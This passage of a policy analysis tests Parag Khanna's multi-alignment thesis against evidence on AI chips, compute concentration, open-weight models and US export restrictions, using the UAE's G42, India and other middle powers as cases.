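By Khanna's own definition, G42 chose a side. He told FARSIGHT that multi-aligned countries "don't choose one side or the other", and Xiao said his company had to. To work with American companies, G42 had to remove Huawei's servers and sell its Chinese shares, whereas a buyer who simply prefers one supplier can usually keep some products from another. This weakens a reply Khanna could make, that G42 simply picked the better product, although G42 did say that it wanted to work with the most advanced AI companies, which were American.

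The UAE itself, however, joined BRICS, a group that includes China and Russia, in January 2024, a few weeks after Xiao's announcement. This is multi-alignment in Khanna's sense, since the country builds diplomatic ties with one group and gets its AI chips elsewhere. But the seller of the chips also cares about what else the buyer purchases. Khanna's marketplace works best when a country can keep its deals separate, and a seller with a near monopoly can make one deal depend on the others.

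The UAE has still bargained well in some respects. The July rule also opened access to military equipment, satellites and civil nuclear technology, and the country will host a large AI campus. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* puts the first part at one gigawatt, about a fifth of the total plan. Washington had reasons besides chip policy to be generous. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) credits the UAE's support for American military operations and notes its promise to match investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure.

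G42 has mostly lost the option to leave. It looked for suppliers besides Nvidia, but Semafor still describes the UAE as "going all-in on US-made chips", so G42 is diversifying among companies, not countries. Without Huawei, it has less leverage over Washington when the terms change. If G42 had an American majority owner, the Emiratis would no longer be able to decide to switch back.

### Can states bargain well without a bloc?

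Critics of Khanna's view think G42's experience will become more common. *China's Digital Silk Road and Malaysia's Technological Neutrality* (Carrozza and Bruni, 2023) examines a dispute over Malaysia's 5G. In 2021, a state company gave Ericsson a ten-year contract, partly because its offer was the cheapest. A later government planned a second network that Huawei could help build, and American and European diplomats warned of security risks. In meetings in Kuala Lumpur, the researchers heard much more about cost, coverage and the state's monopoly than about the rivalry between the powers. That supports Khanna's account of what governments want. But they concluded that pressure from Washington and Beijing was shrinking Southeast Asia's room for manoeuvre.

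One remedy would be for middle powers to work together. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to do this at Davos in January 2026, in groups that vary by issue. In a conversation that April, Khanna discussed why the speech resonated, but the Lowy Institute's *Globalisation always wins* (2026) gives only the topics and his conclusion that every attempt to unwind globalisation ends up deepening it.

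Shidore (2026), in *Can Middle Powers Gel?*, is sympathetic to Carney's idea but sees serious obstacles. Middle powers are near different great powers and fear different things. A country worried about its large neighbour usually turns to another great power, because a distant middle power can offer less help. India, for example, has turned to the United States against China. Rich and poor middle powers also disagree about climate, migration and trade. When President Trump imposed tariffs in 2025, nearly every government negotiated alone, and many got a bad deal. Shidore thinks even small coalitions need more patience than today's leaders have shown.

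Khanna's closest answer is in his 2021 essay, where he argues that states can resist a great power without acting as a bloc. After Sri Lanka leased a port to China for 99 years in 2017, countries from Kenya to Myanmar moved to reduce their exposure to Chinese loans. China has 14 neighbours, and a quarrel with one makes the others more careful. He wrote that these reactions "are not a coordinated containment strategy", though he thought they could support one. He also asks Washington to build "strength in numbers" among China's neighbours, so he didn't think separate resistance was always enough.

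His argument is convincing when a state wants to refuse something. Kenya can turn down a loan whether or not Pakistan does, and each refusal weakens the lender a little. The argument is much less convincing when several states want the same scarce product from one seller. G42 and Humain are both trying to make their countries the Gulf's centre for AI computing. If one holds out for better terms, the other can accept the current terms and build first.

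A bloc would help with chips only if it included the countries that make essential parts of them, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, all of which depend on American protection. Rules about data are more promising. Shidore notes that the European Union and many developing countries already regard data as a resource that states should control. They can make these rules at home without an American licence, and foreign AI companies that want customers there would have to follow them.

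## Is AI a two-country race, or is it spreading as he says?

Khanna's most direct claim about AI is that it won't be a "two-horse race" between the United States and China. He said this to India Today after the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to a summary on his website, he argued that diffusion, the spread of the technology to those who use, copy or adapt it, is weakening the two countries' duopoly. He also said that India's digital public infrastructure, its shared systems for identity and payments, is cheap and trusted, and so appeals to countries wary of both American corporate dominance and Chinese state control.

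The summary gives no figures for either claim, and the records of his other AI talks add little. In November 2025 he discussed AI and the global balance with Kishore Mahbubani, a former Singaporean diplomat who also writes about Asia's rise. The note on their dialogue, *AI, Power, and Progress*, lists topics such as governance and trade tensions but not their arguments. Another note, *Global Trade and AI*, describes a *Financial Times* conversation about how trade and AI are making Asia more central to the world economy.

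AI can spread in different ways. A hospital in Kenya might use an American chatbot, a university in Indonesia might adapt a downloaded model to a local language, and a company in France might try to match the best American models. The hospital becomes more dependent on a foreign company and the university somewhat less. Only the French company, if it succeeded, would create another AI power.

### India's strength is in putting technology to use

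India has a good record of delivering digital services to large numbers of people. The NDTV opinion article *India's AI Impact Goes Beyond the US-China Binary* describes the main systems: Aadhaar for digital identity, UPI for real-time payments, and ONDC, an open network for online marketplaces. Together they support services for over a billion people. They should also make AI more useful, since an assistant that can confirm a farmer's identity and pay out a subsidy does more than one that only answers questions.

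At the summit, India tried to extend this approach to AI. The two main results were a charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI resources and MAITRI, a platform meant to give governments and researchers shared building blocks so that each country doesn't have to start from scratch. Carnegie India reports that the Indian official Saurabh Garg linked both to India's experience with Aadhaar and UPI. Participants in the discussions behind them also raised the uneven concentration of compute, which a charter can't fix by itself.

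Khanna's point about trust is plausible. A government can copy the design of an Indian system and run its own version, and India is less able than Washington or Beijing to use the relationship to pressure that government. But exporting a payment network doesn't make India a rival to the companies that build AI models.

India's systems also depend heavily on private firms, many of them American. The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, summarising a Brookings Institution report, says that India has added domestic applications to infrastructure that relies on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for cloud services. Google Pay and Walmart-controlled PhonePe have long handled most payments on UPI. A country that adopts India's approach to escape American corporate dominance could still end up depending on the same companies.

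India is trying to spread this risk. According to The Innovator, it is exploring AI chips from Google, AMD, Cerebras and SambaNova as well as Nvidia, and models from China's DeepSeek. It is also shifting work on its national cloud towards Indian companies such as Tata, Reliance and Airtel. All five chip suppliers are American, so India is diversifying its chip supply across companies but not countries, much as G42 did. In cloud services, it is replacing foreign private companies with domestic ones, which reduces its exposure to US government decisions but doesn't make the infrastructure any more public.

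### Borrowing a model

Open-weight models are better evidence for Khanna. Anyone with suitable hardware can download one, run it locally and train it further on their own languages or records, and the developer can't switch that copy off. As of late 2026, the best of these models are Chinese, and they trail the leading public American models by some months. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a 2025 version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen, after using models from Google and Meta for earlier versions.

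*Sovereignty by Download*, from the Canadian policy institute CIGI, calls Chinese laboratories the world's dominant publishers of open-weight AI. Part of the models' appeal is political, because a government that runs one in its own jurisdiction doesn't have to rely on an American company whose terms an American president can change. Publishing the most models doesn't prove that a country has the most users, and it is hard to count the foreign organisations using Chinese models because anyone can run a downloaded copy without telling the developer.

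Using a model a few months behind the best hardly matters for translating forms or advising farmers, but it could matter a great deal to a bank whose attackers have a newer one. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Sam Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, call the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". A buyer can credibly threaten to leave an American supplier for a free Chinese model only when this premium is small.

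Comparisons of public models can understate the premium. The American AI company Anthropic offers the public a more limited version of its most advanced model, Mythos, under the name Fable. A government without access to Mythos is further from the frontier than a ranking of public models suggests.

Open-weight models fit Khanna's picture of a marketplace, but they don't make it multipolar. Users who reject American terms are mostly turning to Chinese models, and they depend on Chinese companies to keep publishing new ones. If a Chinese developer sells its next model instead of giving it away, its foreign users keep the old one and gradually fall behind.

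### Who can build the most advanced models?

The evidence on building frontier models is much less favourable to Khanna. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, estimates in Foreign Affairs that American firms control roughly 70 per cent of AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 per cent, which is close to Segal's estimate.

The American share has not necessarily fallen from Segal's 75 per cent, because Segal counts by country and Kahl by the company in control. The difference matters in places like the Gulf. When an American company fills a data centre in Abu Dhabi with chips, compute spreads geographically but stays under American control.

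By either measure the United States is so far ahead in compute that calling the contest a duopoly overstates China's position. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American frontier with a fraction of the computing power. A third country may struggle to do the same, because Chinese companies still have far more compute than companies in France or India and can draw on a large pool of researchers. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) reports that the United States and China together employ 70 per cent of the world's top machine-learning researchers and attract more than twice as much AI investment as all other countries combined.

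### Why other countries might not catch up

In earlier technological revolutions, countries behind the frontier could adopt new inventions gradually and catch up. Winter-Levy and Leicht argue that AI will be different, and their reasons apply directly to Khanna's marketplace. A country can stockpile oil or spare parts in case a supplier cuts it off, but it can't stockpile access to a frontier model, because every query needs a live connection to infrastructure that a few American companies operate and Washington can restrict.

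Building data centres at home solves only part of this problem. A foreign model running in a domestic data centre soon becomes outdated if its developer stops sending updates, and the chips need maintenance and eventually replacement. France and Canada have their own model developers, Mistral and Cohere, but American and Chinese systems are more capable. The leaders also benefit from a cycle in which more compute produces better models, which attract more users and bring in money for more compute.

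A country can't avoid the problem by staying out of AI, either. Criminals can still use the technology against its hospitals, and foreign companies can still use it to undercut its workers. Winter-Levy and Leicht therefore think middle powers could suffer most of the disruption and receive few of the benefits.

An example of what they warned about soon followed. In June 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic announced that it was extending Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and Fable. It also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6, as Winter-Levy and his colleagues recount. Washington later lifted both restrictions, but while the order on Anthropic lasted, foreign customers could not seek a better American offer, because the government had closed off the company's best models to everyone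 abroad.

The episode also complicates Khanna's idea of entropy as it applies to companies. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal, while Washington put roughly $3.3 billion into nondefence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Companies have become the main source of new models, but the June order showed that the government could still tell them whom to serve.

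Khanna could answer, as he does about the dollar, that each cut-off sends customers looking for alternatives. consensusdrift suggests in *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* that the order may have led some countries to speed up their sovereign AI projects (efforts to control the systems they depend on) and others to scale them back. Both reactions make sense, because a government that fears being cut off has a reason to build its own frontier model but may lack the chips or researchers to do it.

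Winter-Levy and Leicht take multi-alignment seriously as a strategy, though they call it hedging. They think Malaysia and much of Southeast Asia come closest to practicing it, and that it can provide cheap, stable access as long as markets stay open and systems work together. If the world divides into blocs, hedgers could lose that access. The alternatives are also risky. A country that sides with one power can become a hostage to it, and a country that underfunds its own models can get stuck in an unprofitable second tier.

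Some of Khanna's middle powers have technological strengths that could give them bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs, and the United States can't quickly replace them. South Korea and Japan are strong in manufacturing and robotics, which could become more valuable as companies try to use AI in the physical world. But most countries have no equivalent of ASML.

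### Are the two leaders building empires?

The historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt go further in an October 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, arguing that the United States and China are building AI empires that can make other countries depend on them even without alliances or force. Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) carries a Chinese translation of the essay.

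From the 1970s to the 2010s, companies could copy software at almost no cost because cheap chips were plentiful. AI makes scarcity important again, because models improve with more data and processing power, which require a great deal of energy, minerals and money. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt conclude that countries below a minimum scale can't compete at all. If they are right, AI could keep spreading for years without producing a third frontier power.

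They describe the result as a core and a periphery. Governments on the periphery run public services on models they can't inspect, and companies there build products on services that the provider could reprice or shut down overnight. Poorer countries supply minerals (Congo and Indonesia) or low-paid workers to label data (Kenya and the Philippines). They compare this to the British Empire, which drew much of its strength from controlling coaling stations, the Suez Canal and telegraph cables. The comparison resembles Farrell and Newman's argument about network hubs.

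"Empire" is too strong a word. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt define an empire as a power that rules people without their explicit consent, but governments usually sign contracts for AI and can sometimes choose a Chinese model over an American one. They can make their argument about dependence without the label, because a buyer who consents to a contract may still have no good way to leave it.

Some of their history supports Khanna's argument. They observe that empires more often exhaust themselves than fall to invaders. America leads in chips and models but has an ageing electricity grid, while China has plenty of electricity but lacks the best chips. The US government spent about $881 billion on interest in 2024, slightly more than it spent on defence. They doubt that any country can combine technological leadership, worldwide commitments and generous welfare for long.

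Watt, a commentator on European economics, disputed the financial part of this case, arguing that public debt is not a crushing burden for a state that issues the currency it borrows in. He also noted that the essay barely mentions Europe, a large omission in an argument about whether two powers can dominate everyone else.

A new invention could weaken the leaders faster than debt could. Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) retells the essay's example of HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship of 1906. The ship was so advanced that it made the rest of Britain's fleet obsolete, which gave Germany a chance to catch up. A much cheaper way of training models could make today's huge data centres obsolete too, although the companies with the most compute might be best placed to exploit it.

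### How the race could become multipolar

The best support for Khanna comes from Chatham House, a London policy institute. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment…* (2026), Katja Bego argues that the AI industry may become multipolar and harder for one or two countries to dominate. She accepts that the United States and China are firmly ahead at the frontier, but thinks changes in defence spending and investment could favour others.

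Governments are spending more on defence and worrying more about relying on foreign suppliers. Some may buy from a domestic or trusted company even if its product is more expensive or less mature. Those orders could help AI companies in Europe, South Korea or Israel grow, much as Silicon Valley began with American defence contracts. The companies could then apply their skills to civilian products.

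Bego also considers what would happen if investors lost patience with the cost of frontier AI. The largest American cloud companies spent over $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025. If the expected profits don't arrive, attention could shift to cheaper open models that are good enough for most jobs. Chatham House distinguishes three races: to reach the frontier, to spread AI through the economy, and to find new uses for it. It expects smaller countries to do better in the last two, which broadly matches the evidence from India.

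However, Bego calls her conclusions speculative. She looks only a short way ahead, assumes fairly steady technical progress and leaves out artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work). Her analysis therefore excludes the future that most worries Winter-Levy and his colleagues, in which fast progress widens the gap and Washington restricts more models.

Bego's multipolar world is also less open than Khanna's. He imagines buyers shopping freely among many sellers, while she expects fragmentation, with governments avoiding foreign suppliers on security grounds and paying more as a result. There would be more AI producers, but each customer might be willing to use fewer of them.

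ISDP (2026), a Stockholm institute, supports Khanna on different grounds. It argues that the chip rivalry has become more restrictive, while the wider world of data, research and open-source software has become more "networked, decentralized, and commercially adaptive", and it sees openings there for India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The distinction is useful, but software needs chips to run on, so a country that gains a great deal of freedom in these fields can still be vulnerable on chips.

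### Managing dependence

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026), a joint report by Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels, takes a position between these camps. In it, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues rank countries by how many layers of the AI stack they lead in. They put the European Union in the top group with the United States and China because its members lead in every layer except computing hardware. India, Japan and Britain are in the next group, as "stack builders".

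This ranking makes the world look much more multipolar than the compute figures do, partly because it counts layers without showing how much power each one gives. Europe's lead in governance lets it set rules for companies that want to sell to Europeans, but European companies still can't train a frontier model if they can't get the chips.

Tanner and colleagues find that controlling the full AI stack is "structurally infeasible for almost any country". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls self-sufficiency a "logistical impossibility" for most countries. Tanner and colleagues recommend "managed interdependence" instead. A government would identify the foreign suppliers it depends on in each layer of the stack, add alternatives where it can afford to, and insist on standards that let it move its data and applications to another provider.

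This is Khanna's multi-alignment as a purchasing policy. It should work fairly well for cloud services and applications, where a government can pay to keep a second supplier ready, but it offers less protection against a shortage of advanced chips. The word "interdependence" also implies that the supplier needs something from the buyer, as it does from Japan but probably not from Laos.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC donate to Brookings, and several of the same companies fund CEPS. These companies would lose business if countries became self-reliant, so readers have some reason for caution, although the report states that donations did not influence its findings. The figures on compute and talent support the same conclusion about self-reliance.

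### Would more AI powers make safety rules harder?

Khanna's documented remarks on AI concern power and access, not whether more AI powers would make common safety rules harder to agree on. In principle, two governments should find it easier to reach a deal than twenty, but the two leading countries haven't reached one so far. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" races, one among companies and the other between the superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement. In a joint essay, Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt propose limits on models that can carry out cyberattacks or design biological agents, but acknowledge that governments would struggle to monitor them.

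Concentrating AI in a few countries can also weaken oversight. According to consensusdrift, America's June order reportedly applied even to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been evaluating the restricted models. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that most of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. With more AI powers, more governments would have the expertise to test models themselves, but more would also have to agree to any halt in development.
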